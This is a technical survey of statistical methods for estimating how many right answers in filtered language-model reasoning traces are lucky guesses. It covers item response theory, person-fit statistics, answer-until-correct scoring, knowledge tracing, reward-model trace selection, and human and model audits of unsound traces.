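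Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, describe guessing parameters as usually poorly identified, citing Maris and Bechger among others. Some researchers fix the guessing parameter, c, instead of estimating it. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) sets c by hand for a test in which people judge whether a string of letters is a real word, and tries separate values for real and invented words. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets c to one divided by the number of options, which makes the fit more stable but brings back the assumption that a guess is blind.

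### How distractors move the floor

That assumption fails when weak answerers can rule out some of the options. Rejecting one absurd distractor out of three raises c from 1/4 to 1/3, and rejecting two raises it to 1/2. A tempting distractor lowers c. If it attracts 70% of weak answerers and the rest are split equally among the other three options, c is 0.1.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found some evidence that these departures matter for language models. To find wrong answer keys, they collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions and fitted curves to 19,164 of the questions. Fixing c at the chance rate hurt their method more than any other parameter restriction they tested.

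For some questions, no guessing floor fits, because the probability of a right answer falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel describe questions on which weak models answer almost at random and stronger ones choose the same plausible wrong answer. On such a question, the weaker model contributes more right answers to a filtered training set, and most of them are probably lucky. A wrong answer key produces the same pattern, and Land and Bikel note that the two cases cannot be distinguished from the responses alone.

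### Guessing that improves with ability

The guessing parameter describes answerers at the bottom of the scale, but a developer usually samples traces from a fairly strong model. A strong model that cannot solve a question may still rule out more options than a weak one. San Martín, del Pino and De Boeck proposed a model in 2006 that allows for this. The guess rate becomes a curve of its own:

P = σ(θ − b) + (1 − σ(θ − b))g, where g = σ(αθ + γ)

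Here γ sets how easy the question is to guess, and α sets how much ability helps with guessing. If α is zero, the guess rate is the same at every ability level, as in the three-parameter model.

A strong model may guess better than weak models do, which can change the lucky share considerably. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time on a question where weak models are right 20% of the time. If its guess rate is also 20%, it solves the question in 75% of attempts, and 6% of its right answers are lucky. If it can instead narrow the choice to two options whenever it fails to solve the question, its guess rate is 50%. It then solves the question in only 60% of attempts, and 25% of its right answers are lucky. A guess rate estimated from weak models can therefore be accurate for them and still understate luck in the training data.

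### An upper limit for slips

In 1981 Barton and Lord added an upper limit d to the curve to allow for slips, such as giving the wrong letter for a solved question. This gives the four-parameter model, P = c + (d − c)σ. The probability that a right answer was a guess is still c(1 − σ)/P, but allowing for slips raises the estimate of σ, so ignoring them overstates this probability for a strong model. With c = 0.2 and an observed success rate of 88%, the probability is 3.4% if d is 1 and 0.6% if d is 0.9.

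Land and Bikel used the upper limit, d, to find wrong answer keys. For each question, they compared a fit with d = 1, in which strong models almost always succeed, to one with d = 0, in which strong models almost always fail. Of the 200 questions where d = 0 fit better by the widest margin, 95% had wrong keys, according to a reference built mainly from the judgments of strong language models. Removing such questions before estimating luck is sensible.

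### Modeling each wrong option

The curves described so far use only whether an answer was right. Bock's nominal response model of 1972 gives every option its own weight, which changes with ability, and the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the options' weights. This is useful because the wrong option a model chooses is evidence about its ability. Fei and colleagues illustrate this with a science question whose answer is the Sun. Models with partial knowledge tend to choose Saturn, while only weaker models tend to choose a more obviously wrong option.

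Bock's model doesn't represent guessing separately. In 1984 Thissen and Steinberg added an unobserved group of answerers who don't know the answer, and whose responses are spread over the options in proportions estimated from the data. Suppose that at some level of ability the right option has a weight of 3, each of three distractors has a weight of 1, and not knowing has a weight of 4, split evenly among the four options. The right option then receives 3 from knowledge and 1 from guessing, out of a total of 10, so the success rate is 40% and the lucky share of right answers is 25%. The knowledge-or-guess formula, which treats every wrong answer as a failed guess, would give a lucky share of 50%.

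Separating these components requires seeing how the option choices change with ability, so percentages from a single ability level are not enough. The approach is therefore most promising when the answerers range from very weak to very strong and the researcher keeps the chosen letters as well as the scores.

### What happened when researchers fitted these models to language models

Researchers have mostly used item response models to shorten benchmarks or find faulty questions, and their papers give more evidence about whether the guessing parameter c improves the fit than about how large it is. Fei and colleagues ran the best test of fit, using answers from 189 language models to 31,554 multiple-choice questions in 14 benchmarks. They hid a fifth of the model–question pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest.

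| Item response model | Right/wrong outcomes predicted correctly | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 80.9% | 0.444 |
| Two-parameter | 81.6% | 0.391 |
| Three-parameter | 82.3% | 0.384 |
| Four-parameter | 82.3% | 0.385 |
| Fei and colleagues' option-level model | 84.0% | 0.354 |

The guessing parameter helped a little, and the upper limit added almost nothing. The option-level model did better than all four, but most of that gain did not come from how it handles guessing, since removing the guessing component lowered its accuracy only from 84.0% to 83.8%. Knowing which distractor a model chose, rather than only whether it was right, doubled the statistical information about its ability on average.

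Their guessing component cannot be used directly to estimate luck. It gives each language model fallback preferences among the answer positions, which count for more when a question is hard for that model. Because it blends these with the model's other preferences before turning them into probabilities, the weight on the fallback is not the probability that the model guessed. The models also had to choose a letter without writing any reasoning first.

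*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) fitted separate curves to 53 sets of questions, using about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The three-parameter model fitted better than the two-parameter one on 43 of the sets, but the gains were tiny. The average loss fell from 0.127 to 0.124 on multiple-choice questions and stayed at 0.389 on mathematics questions with typed answers. These figures measure fit to the same data used to estimate the curves, where an extra parameter nearly always helps, so they are weaker evidence than predictions of answers hidden during fitting.

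*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) counted safe replies as right answers and compared fits using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters, BIC more heavily. Adding a guessing parameter improved AIC on only one benchmark, and BIC never favored anything beyond the two-parameter model. However, there is less reason to expect a guessing floor here, because a safe reply is not a choice among lettered options.

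*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) fitted three-parameter curves to between 3,467 and 4,680 models per benchmark, then used the curves to choose a few informative questions for each new model and predict its full score. On TruthfulQA, the average error was 0.023 with the guessing parameter and 0.049 without it. On WinoGrande, it was 0.048 with the parameter and 0.025 without it, although the two-parameter version also used more questions. The WinoGrande result is surprising because each question has only two options, which should make a guessing floor especially useful.

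### Are the estimated floors really guess rates?

Guess rates should be higher on multiple-choice questions than on questions with open answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) partly confirm this in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. They fitted a four-parameter model to the answers of 12 language models on 41,871 questions, and the three benchmarks with the highest average guessing parameters were ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU, all multiple choice. But HumanEval, where a model must write a working program, ranked above GPQA Diamond, where it chooses among four options, even though random guessing would be right a quarter of the time on GPQA Diamond and almost never on HumanEval.

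Easiness is a likely explanation. Across the 11 benchmarks, easier ones tended to have higher guessing parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.85. If even the weaker models usually answer a question correctly, there are few failures from which to estimate its guessing parameter, and the estimate can be high just because the question is easy. Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters per question from just 12 right-or-wrong results. Their estimates were stable when they refitted the model to subsets of the questions, but every refit used the same 12 language models, so the check did not test whether a different group would give different estimates.

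Dhar and colleagues divided the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The guessing parameters for their typed mathematics questions had an average rank correlation of 0.71 between the halves, so they were picking up something consistent about those questions, even though there were no options to guess among. Li and colleagues warn that in language models the floor may reflect answer preferences, prompting conventions, memorization or learned shortcuts instead of random guessing. That seems right, so putting a fitted c into the lucky-share formula can give a precise estimate of something other than luck.

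### From people to language models

Human tests often have thousands of test takers and comparatively few questions, while studies of language models often have the reverse. The models are also related, so if fifty fine-tuned versions of one base model all choose the same option, a fit can wrongly treat one shared habit as fifty independent pieces of evidence. Land and Bikel excluded models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar, but still consider their effective number of independent models to be below 114. Data on which option each model chose make small groups of models more useful. Fei and colleagues obtained useful question parameters from as few as five models, and about 40 models were nearly as good as the full set.

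Item response models can also be fitted to the probabilities that language models assign to the options. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use the probability of the right option as a fractional response between 0 and 1. Under the usual rule, a model scores 1 if its top choice is right, so a model that gives 0.28 to the right option and 0.24 to each of three distractors would score 1. Its fractional response would be 0.28, close to the 0.25 of a blind guess. In their simulations, adding 50 models with fractional responses to 100 models with right/wrong scores improved the estimates of the question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 models with right/wrong scores.

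They applied the method to 6,544 model entries on MMLU, using a two-parameter curve with no guessing floor. In high-school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions received a discrimination of zero, meaning that stronger models did no better on them. The missing floor may explain some of these zeros. If most models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, the data are nearly flat at around 0.25, and a curve that must otherwise fall to zero can match them only by being flat.

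Option probabilities are harder to use for reasoning models, because the probability of a letter depends on the trace that comes before it. Repeated sampling can be used instead: if 14 of 32 traces reach the right answer, the fractional response is 14/32. This is rarely possible in human testing, because people remember questions they have already seen, but a language model can start fresh each time. As Takayama and Shimizu point out, though, repeated answers from the same model reduce noise without adding independent respondents. A fit that counted 32 attempts by one model as 32 separate models would greatly understate the uncertainty about the question.

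Memorized questions are a more serious problem for the lucky-share formula. Suppose almost every model has seen a question and its answer in training, so that even weak models get it right 90% of the time. With c = 0.9 and σ = 0.3, the formula gives a lucky share of 68%, even though possibly none of the right answers were guesses. Zhou and colleagues treat unusually high guessing parameters as a possible sign of this contamination. Questions with wrong keys offer a useful check, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong key unless it has seen the key or shares its bias. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model trained to score other models' responses) agreed with 78% of the keys they had flagged as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%.

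### Applying the formula to kept traces

None of these studies applies the formula to filtered training traces. To do so, a developer would need several unrelated models, some of them weak, in addition to the model that wrote the traces. These models would answer each training question several times, with the same prompt and the same opportunity to reason. The weak models should be able to choose a valid letter, because a model that cannot follow the answer format scores below chance for reasons unrelated to guessing. The developer would record every letter chosen, remove questions with suspect answer keys, and add some questions with typed answers, whose guess rate is close to zero. The weak models and the typed questions would provide the two anchors that the equal-discrimination example lacks.

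After fitting the curves, the developer would calculate c(1 − σ)/P for the trace-writing model on each question, then average the results, weighting each by the number of traces kept for that question. In this invented example, the model attempts each of three four-option questions 16 times.

| Question | c | σ | Success rate | Expected traces kept | Expected lucky traces | Lucky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
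| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 92% | 14.7 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 47.5% | 7.6 | 2.8 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 46% | 7.4 | 5.8 | 78% |
| All | | | | 29.7 | 8.9 | 30% |

The model has almost the same success rate on questions 2 and 3, so its own scores give no reason to treat them differently. Their lucky shares differ only because the other models' answers show that question 3 is easier to guess. Assuming a guess rate of 1/4 for all three questions would give an overall lucky share of 21% instead of 30%. If the developer kept one right trace per question, the overall lucky share would be about 39%, because question 1 would no longer supply half of the data.

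The developer should report a range, because the 30% estimate assumes that the model guesses only after failing to solve a question. If the model looks for cues first, the same fitted curves imply that 46% of the kept traces came from a cue. Letting the guess rate vary with ability could raise the estimate further, while memorized answers could make it much too high. The fit also doesn't distinguish between traces for the same question, so the seven or so traces kept for question 3 all get the same 78% probability of being lucky, whatever their reasoning looks like.

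## Statistical tests for spotting individual lucky answers

A developer who has estimated the share of lucky traces still does not know which ones to remove. In *The Effect of the Number of Distractors*, Jonsdottir, Jonmundsson and colleagues (2021) gave about 270 statistics students questions with one to seven distractors. The estimated success rate fell from 91% with one distractor to 83% with seven. Assuming that students who knew the material were always right, the researchers calculated that 17.3% of the students were guessing, but the calculation did not identify which ones.

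Researchers who study testing have also tried to identify which individual answers were guesses. Most of their methods compare an answer with the same person's other answers, and some also use evidence such as how long the person took.

### Right on hard questions, wrong on easy ones

Someone who gets easy questions wrong but hard ones right may have guessed the hard ones. Guttman suggested in 1950 that such patterns could help identify lucky guesses, according to *Diagnosing Person Misfit* (Rudner, Wright and colleagues, 1995). A Guttman error is a pair of questions on which a person gets the easier one wrong and the harder one right. In 1977, van der Flier introduced a statistic called G that counts these pairs, according to *Package 'PerFit'*, a statistical software manual. G is one of many person-fit statistics, which measure how unusual a person's pattern of answers is.

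In this invented example, a fitted item response model gives two language models the same ability, and therefore the same expected success rate on each question.

| Question | Expected success rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | right | right |
| 2 | 90% | right | wrong |
| 3 | 85% | right | right |
| 4 | 75% | right | wrong |
| 5 | 60% | right | right |
| 6 | 45% | wrong | wrong |
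| 7 | 35% | wrong | right |
| 8 | 25% | wrong | right |
| Guttman errors | | 0 | 9 |
| l_z | | 1.22 | −2.50 |

Both models have five right answers. Model A has no Guttman errors, while Model B has nine out of a possible 15. For example, Model B's wrong answer to question 2 forms an error with each of its right answers to questions 3, 5, 7 and 8.

Counting pairs ignores how far apart the questions are in difficulty. Drasgow, Levine and Williams proposed a statistic in 1985 that takes this into account:

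l_z = Σ(x − p)w / √(Σp(1 − p)w²), where w = ln(p/(1 − p))

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the expected success rate. The weight w is large for very easy and very hard questions and zero for a question with a 50% expected success rate. A strongly negative l_z means the answers are unlikely for someone of that ability.

Eight questions allow only 256 patterns of right and wrong answers, and the probabilities of all the patterns that score as low as Model B's add up to 2.4%. If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, the probability of a score this low would be 0.6%. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024) explain in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* that the normal distribution is exact only with infinitely many questions and a known ability. They propose corrections for short tests and estimated abilities.

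Even with these corrections, the statistic needs many questions. In their simulations, some people guessed at random on the easiest sixth of the test. At the 5% significance level, the version they recommend detected 32% of these people on a 12-question test and 82% on a 72-question test. On a real licensing exam with 170 questions, it flagged 35% of the 48 examinees whom the testing program suspected of cheating, but also 20% of the other 1,596.

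A more basic problem with using person-fit statistics to find lucky traces is that failures can affect them more than unexpected successes do, and the outcome filter has already discarded the failures. In the example, Model B's failures on questions 2 and 4 lower its person-fit score more than twice as much as its successes on questions 7 and 8. Strong models will often show this pattern, because their unexpected answers are mostly failures. Rudner and colleagues describe something similar in a US national mathematics assessment, where careless errors by strong students caused more misfit than lucky guesses by weak ones.

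A lucky answer to a hard question may not count as unusual. Gorney and colleagues generated normal answers from three-parameter curves with guessing parameters between 0.05 and 0.30, so normal behavior included some guessing on hard questions. They also caution that these statistics are suited to detecting general misfit in a person's answers, and that other methods may be better for single answers.

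For language models, the closest counterpart to a person is a model's full set of answers in one subject. If a model solves several hard chemistry questions but fails easier ones, a developer could read its correct chemistry answers first, though memorization or specialized training might explain this pattern instead of luck. Treating each of 32 runs through a dataset as a separate person would not work, because swapping traces between runs would change which run looked unusual without changing any of the traces.

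### Answers given too quickly

Response time gives separate evidence about each answer. *What happens when test takers disengage* (2019), from the testing organization NWEA, defines rapid guessing as answering too quickly to have understood the question. Researchers set a minimum time for each question, often by looking for a cluster of very fast answers, and treat anything faster as a guess. In 2005, Wise and Kong used this method to measure a person's effort as the fraction of questions on which they take at least the minimum time.

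The method assumes that nobody can solve the question in less than the minimum time. NWEA cites an abrupt change in accuracy around that threshold as one piece of evidence for this. But some people who are trying answer very fast and some who are not trying answer slowly, so the two groups' response times overlap. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (2026) calls errors inevitable because of this overlap.

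Students can also guess slowly, for example by picking C after working on a question for three minutes and getting nowhere. For a trace, the natural counterpart of response time is length in tokens, since a model writes at a roughly steady rate. A trace that names a letter after one sentence resembles a rapid guess, while a long trace that fails to solve the question and then names a letter resembles a slow one.

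### Second tries after a wrong answer

In answer-until-correct tests, students keep choosing options until they pick the right one. *Solving measurement problems with an answer-until-correct scoring procedure* (Wilcox, 1981) shows how to use the later choices to estimate how many students knew the answer. Unlike the usual correction for guessing, this method allows for partial knowledge.

It assumes that people who don't know the answer rule out as many distractors as they can and then choose at random among the remaining options. Someone with two or more options left is equally likely to find the right one on the first try or the second. With three options left, for example, the chance is 1/3 on the first try and 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 on the second. The proportion who are right on the second try, p₂, therefore equals the proportion who guessed right on the first. If p₁ is the proportion who are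 right on the first try, then

known share = p₁ − p₂ and lucky share of first-try right answers = p₂/p₁

Suppose 100 students answer a four-option question, and 60 are right on the first try, 20 on the second, 12 on the third and 8 on the fourth. Of the 60 correct first-try answers, 20 (33%) were lucky. The knowledge-or-guess formula would give 22%.

The later tries also provide a check on the model. If it is correct, the proportion of students who succeed should never rise from the second try onward. Misinformed students can break this pattern by choosing the right option only after their preferred distractors have failed. Wilcox's *Bounds on the k out of n Reliability of a Test* describes an earlier set of 30 questions, two of which did not fit the model well.

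To apply this to traces, a developer could tell the model that its answer in each failed trace was wrong and ask it to choose again. The estimate would still apply to the question, not to individual right answers. The second try should be a quick choice based on the work already done, because a model that reasons from scratch may solve the question this time, and Wilcox's method would count that as evidence of luck.

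This could cause a large error. Suppose a model solves a four-option question in 40% of attempts and otherwise guesses blindly. It is right in 55 of 100 first attempts, and 15 of those answers, or 27%, are lucky. If it then retries the other 45 from scratch with the three remaining options, it solves 18 and guesses 9 correctly, so p₂ is 27%. The formula would put the lucky share at 27/55, or 49%.

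### Removing answers to questions that are too hard

Another approach, proposed by Wright in *Some Comments About Guessing*, is to define a lucky guess as an improbable right answer and remove such answers from the data. Waller (1989), in *Modeling guessing behavior*, also considers the Ability Removing Random Guessing model, which is designed to keep random guessing out of ability estimates.

Removing only the improbable right answers makes a question look too hard, because the wrong answers remain. Andrich, Marais and Humphry avoided this bias in 2012 with a tailored analysis. They fit the Rasch model to all the answers, removed every answer, right or wrong, for which the person's expected success rate was below a cut-off, and fit the model again. If guessing has made hard questions look easier than they are, their estimated difficulty rises in the second fit.

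The method assumes that people mainly guess when a question is far above their ability. Suppose a person solves a four-option question with the probability given by the Rasch curve and otherwise guesses blindly. If the question is 1.1 units above the person's ability, the chance of solving it is 25%, and 43% of right answers are lucky. The lucky share rises to 65% at two units and 83% at three. So with a cut-off at 1.1 units, more than half of the right answers just beyond it are not lucky.

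That loss matters less when estimating how difficult questions are, because the analyst needs an unbiased sample of answers and can accept a smaller one. The closest equivalent for a developer is to drop questions on which the model's success rate or solvability (the probability that its true success rate is above chance) is low. This discards the lucky traces for those questions along with any real solutions.

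### Guess and slip rates for a skill

Tutoring software often has to decide whether a student who answered correctly has really learned something. Corbett and Anderson introduced a method for this in 1995, called Bayesian knowledge tracing. The student either has a skill or doesn't. A student without it is right with probability g, the guess rate, and a student with it is wrong with probability s, the slip rate. If L is the probability that the student had the skill before a right answer, the probability that the answer was lucky is

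(1 − L)g / (L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g)

The software updates L after each answer, and adds a chance that the student learned the skill from the exercise.

Suppose L starts at 50%, g is 25%, s is 10% and the student learns nothing between questions. A right answer to the first question has a 22% chance of being lucky. A right answer to the third question on the same skill has a 94% chance of being lucky if the student failed the first two, and a 2% chance if the student got both right.

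A developer could group the training questions by skill and calculate the same probability for each right answer. Ordinary sampling does not change a model's weights, so the learning rate would be zero and the order of the questions would not matter. The learning rate would be above zero between rounds of training. The developer would also have to keep a record of the failed traces, because a right answer is suspicious when the model fails related questions.

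The method's main weakness is that it assumes a model either has a skill or lacks it. A model may apply the rule for conditional probability correctly to small numbers but misapply it in a longer problem. Some skills will also have a higher guess rate because their questions have weaker distractors. But of the psychometric methods that use only right and wrong answers, this one seems the most useful for flagging lucky answers, because it uses evidence from related questions and gives each right answer a probability of being lucky.

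### Choosing among right answers to the same question

A developer needs evidence from the traces or from the model's internal state to tell apart right answers to the same question. Schumann and Riezler tested several kinds of evidence in an experiment on choosing sound traces.

They sampled 32 traces per question from Llama 3 models with one billion and eight billion parameters. From the traces that gave the most common answer to a question, each selection method had to choose the one most likely to have sound reasoning. They used the same 200 questions per dataset for every method. AQuA has five options per question, and they used multiple-choice versions of the mathematics datasets MATH and GSM8K with four and six options. The table gives process accuracy, the percentage of chosen traces whose reasoning GPT-4.1 judged fully correct.

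| Selection method | AQuA: 1B | AQuA: 8B | MATH: 1B | MATH: 8B | GSM8K: 1B | GSM8K: 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.0 | 81.5 | 45.7 | 63.3 | 66.0 | 90.2 |
| Shortest | 47.0 | 87.0 | 51.5 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 94.0 |
| Longest | 26.0 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Chain-of-Probe score | 52.0 | 61.5 | 54.5 | 49.5 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| Faithfulness score | 37.5 | 71.0 | 39.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 87.0 |
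| Answer confidence | 57.5 | 84.0 | 48.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 92.0 |
| Outcome reward model | 67.3 | 90.3 | 64.5 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 95.7 |
| Outcome reward model with solvability | 70.0 | 92.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 | 88.7 | 96.2 |
| Best possible | 79.5 | 96.0 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 98.0 |

The best possible result is below 100% because some questions had no sound trace to choose. On AQuA, 20.5% of questions had none for the smaller model and 4% had none for the larger one.

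Answer confidence is the probability the model gives to its answer letter at the end of the trace. It beat random choice in every column, but on AQuA the gain shrank from 10.5 points for the smaller model to 2.5 for the larger one. A model may be confident because it reasoned well or because it is repeating a familiar answer.

Two other methods score a trace by when the model settles on its answer. After each step, Schumann and Riezler made the model choose an answer letter and recorded the probability of the correct one. The Chain-of-Probe score is higher for traces where this probability is high early and then rises, while the faithfulness score is higher for traces where it stays low until late. Although these patterns are nearly opposite, both methods did worse than random choice with the larger model. The timing of the answer therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the reasoning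 is sound.

The outcome reward model did much better. It is a small neural network that takes the base model's internal state at the end of a trace as input and predicts whether the answer is right. Schumann and Riezler trained it on about three million traces for AQuA questions, labeling right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. In their modified version, the label for a right answer is the question's solvability instead of 1. On AQuA, the ordinary version achieved 62% of the possible improvement over random choice for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, while the modified version achieved 71% and 72%.

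Solvability helps by changing what the network learns in training, even though it is the same for every trace of a question. Right answers to questions that the base model probably can't solve get low labels, so the network learns to give low scores to traces that resemble them. It can then score individual traces for a new question in the same way. The improvement over the ordinary version was small but consistent, with p-values across the three datasets of 0.012 for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger one.

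GPT-4.1's judgments seem reliable enough for these comparisons. On 200 human-labeled GSM8K traces, its judgments matched the labels 97% of the time, and in all six disagreements it rejected a trace that people had accepted.

The experiment probably makes the task look easier than it would be for a developer filtering a whole training set. Every question had at least six traces, so the experiment left out questions with only a few right answers, where lucky traces are most common. The methods also only had to rank traces for the same question, whereas a filter has to decide whether each trace is good enough to keep, even if it is the only one for its question. The judge assessed soundness, so a lucky guess followed by a valid argument would have counted as a success.

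### Why long traces did worse

Choosing the longest trace gave the worst result in every column. On AQuA, it lowered process accuracy from 47.0% to 26.0% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 53.0% for the larger one. Choosing the shortest trace was no better than choosing one at random for the smaller model on AQuA and GSM8K, but it was better on all three datasets for the larger model.

People answer quickly when they have stopped trying, often because the test has no consequences for them. A model doesn't get bored or want to leave early. Its training encourages it to write out reasoning even when it isn't making progress, so the trace may grow longer as the model repeats calculations or tries new approaches. It still has to give an answer at the end, like a student who guesses after three minutes.

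The judge's strictness probably also explains part of the result. GPT-4.1 had to decide whether the whole trace was correct, and a longer trace has more steps that could be wrong. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct, a ten-step trace is free of errors 82% of the time and a 40-step trace only 45%. Some of the rejected long traces may have contained a harmless slip in an otherwise valid argument.

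Schumann and Riezler compared only traces by the same model for the same question with the same answer, so their results don't justify removing long traces in general. Harder questions often need more working, and a length limit for the whole dataset would remove many of their solutions. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, compared seven models on 39 benchmarks and found a correlation of only −0.15 between average length and accuracy. They add that longer reasoning usually goes with better performance when the model and task are fixed. Schumann and Riezler's results also don't show that very short traces are safe, because the shortest of 20 traces may still contain a full calculation. Flagging a trace that names a letter with no working is still reasonable.

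Kim and Yang propose a different measure, based on how the argument is built. A classifier labels each sentence as a claim, evidence, a qualification and so on, and sequences such as evidence followed by a claim raise the score. Kim and Yang note that lucky guesses can get low scores despite being right, which is a drawback for predicting accuracy but useful for finding lucky traces. But the average scores of right and wrong answers differed by only 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the subject, so the score would misclassify many individual traces. It also doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a fluent argument from a false premise can score well.

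### The cost of flagging the wrong traces

The usefulness of a flag depends on how common lucky traces are. Suppose a test catches 70% of lucky traces and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | 20% lucky | 3% lucky |
|---|---|---|
| Kept traces before flagging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lucky traces flagged | 140 | 21 |
| Other traces flagged | 80 | 97 |
| Lucky share after removing flagged traces | 7.7% | 1.0% |

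In the first case, most of the traces the developer removes are lucky. In the second, the developer removes 97 useful traces along with 21 lucky ones, so 82% of the removed traces are not lucky. A developer should therefore estimate the share of lucky traces before choosing how strict a test to use.

Missing a lucky trace leaves an example in the training set that may teach the model to write bad arguments, or to hide a guess behind a plausible one. Flagging a good trace wastes the computing power used to produce it. Most of these methods flag right answers to hard questions more readily, so a strict filter discards more of the good traces on those questions and shifts the training set towards what the model can already do.

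Schumann and Riezler's reward models are an example of this drawback. Adding solvability lowered the smaller model's accuracy on AQuA from 66.3% to 63.1% when the task was to choose a trace with the right answer, rather than a sound trace among those with the same answer. It made no difference for the larger model. Schumann and Riezler suggest choosing the answer with the ordinary reward model, then using the modified one to choose among the traces that reach it.

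The harm from a wrong flag also depends on how many other right traces the question has. If 28 of 32 attempts are right, the developer can discard most of them and still keep a good one. If only one is right, discarding it leaves the question with no right traces, but that trace was probably lucky. Selection matters most between these extremes, when a question has both lucky and good traces. Asking the question again with its options in a new order could provide further evidence.

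## Audits: what people and model judges find when they read the traces

The most direct way to find unsound traces is to read them. In an audit, people or a second language model read a sample of traces with right answers and decide whether the working supports the answer. Their estimates of the unsound share range from about 1% to more than 50%, partly because the models and questions differ and partly because the readers counted different things as errors.

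### How strict the reader is

Yeadon and colleagues asked three frontier models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 237 traces, 154 reached the right answer. Physicists read about three quarters of the traces, and two language models debated all of them, looking for the first step containing a false claim. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

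By that standard, 24 of the 154 right-answer traces (16%) contain an error. Only two of them lack a valid argument for their answer, which is 1.3% of the right-answer traces, or 0.8% of all 237. The error rate among right answers is therefore twelve times higher when any false step counts than when only a step that the answer depends on counts. With just two cases, the true share of right-answer traces without a valid argument could be as high as about 5%.

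Two is also a minimum, because a missing proof or an unsupported but plausible claim did not count as an error under the rules. A trace that skipped steps to reach the right answer but contained no false statements would have passed as clean.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does count such jumps as faults. Its annotators checked mathematics solutions with right answers for four kinds of fault: missing steps, faulty logic, wrong calculations, and misunderstandings of a concept or of the problem. They could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, and they accepted mistakes that the model later corrected. This standard is looser than the physicists' on harmless slips but stricter on gaps.

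One of their printed examples is a competition problem whose answer is a remainder after division by 1,000. The trace is plainly unsound. It has seven steps with headings, each introducing a calculation that the model never carries out, and then gives the correct answer, 245. A blind guess would be right about one time in a thousand, so the model probably didn't get the answer by luck and more likely remembered it from its training data.

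The rule about minor errors leaves much to the annotator's judgment. In another example, the model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as about 3.32 instead of about 3.85, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. The annotators counted this as a calculation error, although a reader could fairly have called it a slip that made no difference.

Experts who follow the same rules also disagree. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one. They disagreed most over reasoning that explores an idea and then drops it. In the main study, the physicists and the debating models agreed on 79% of the traces they both covered when judging whether there was an error, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 right-answer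 traces with errors. A different adjudicator could easily have moved the 16% figure several points up or down.

### Harder questions have more unsound traces

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) showed the effect of difficulty in an early audit, reported in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They had built Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, and they read its 62-billion-parameter version's answers to questions from MATH, a dataset of school and competition problems with typed answers. They counted a trace with a right answer as a false positive if its reasoning was incomplete or incorrect.

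| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound share | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

The average gives more weight to the levels where Minerva was right more often. Weighting all five levels equally, and counting "under 5%" as zero, would give 11%. A developer who keeps one trace per question also gives harder questions more weight. The samples were small, with twenty questions per level. If 30% means six traces out of twenty, the true figure for level 5 could be from about 12% to 54%.

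Lewkowycz and colleagues also looked at questions that Minerva got right only once in 256 attempts, after majority voting had failed to find the right answer. They estimated that 30% of these lone right answers were unsound. The share could be much higher on multiple-choice questions. By the theorem on lone right answers described earlier, blind guessing on a four-option question would make 98% of them lucky.

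*Mining or Synthesis?* finds the same pattern with far fewer attempts. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answered mathematics problems up to eight times each without extended reasoning, and a program compared its answers with the key. The study grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce at least one right and one wrong answer. Three mathematicians with doctorates read 100 traces with right answers from each group, without knowing which group a trace came from.

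| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 35% could be. The overall unsound share for this model would be lower than any of these figures, because the grouping leaves out problems that the model got right every time. Only one mathematician read each trace, so the study does not measure how often two would have agreed.

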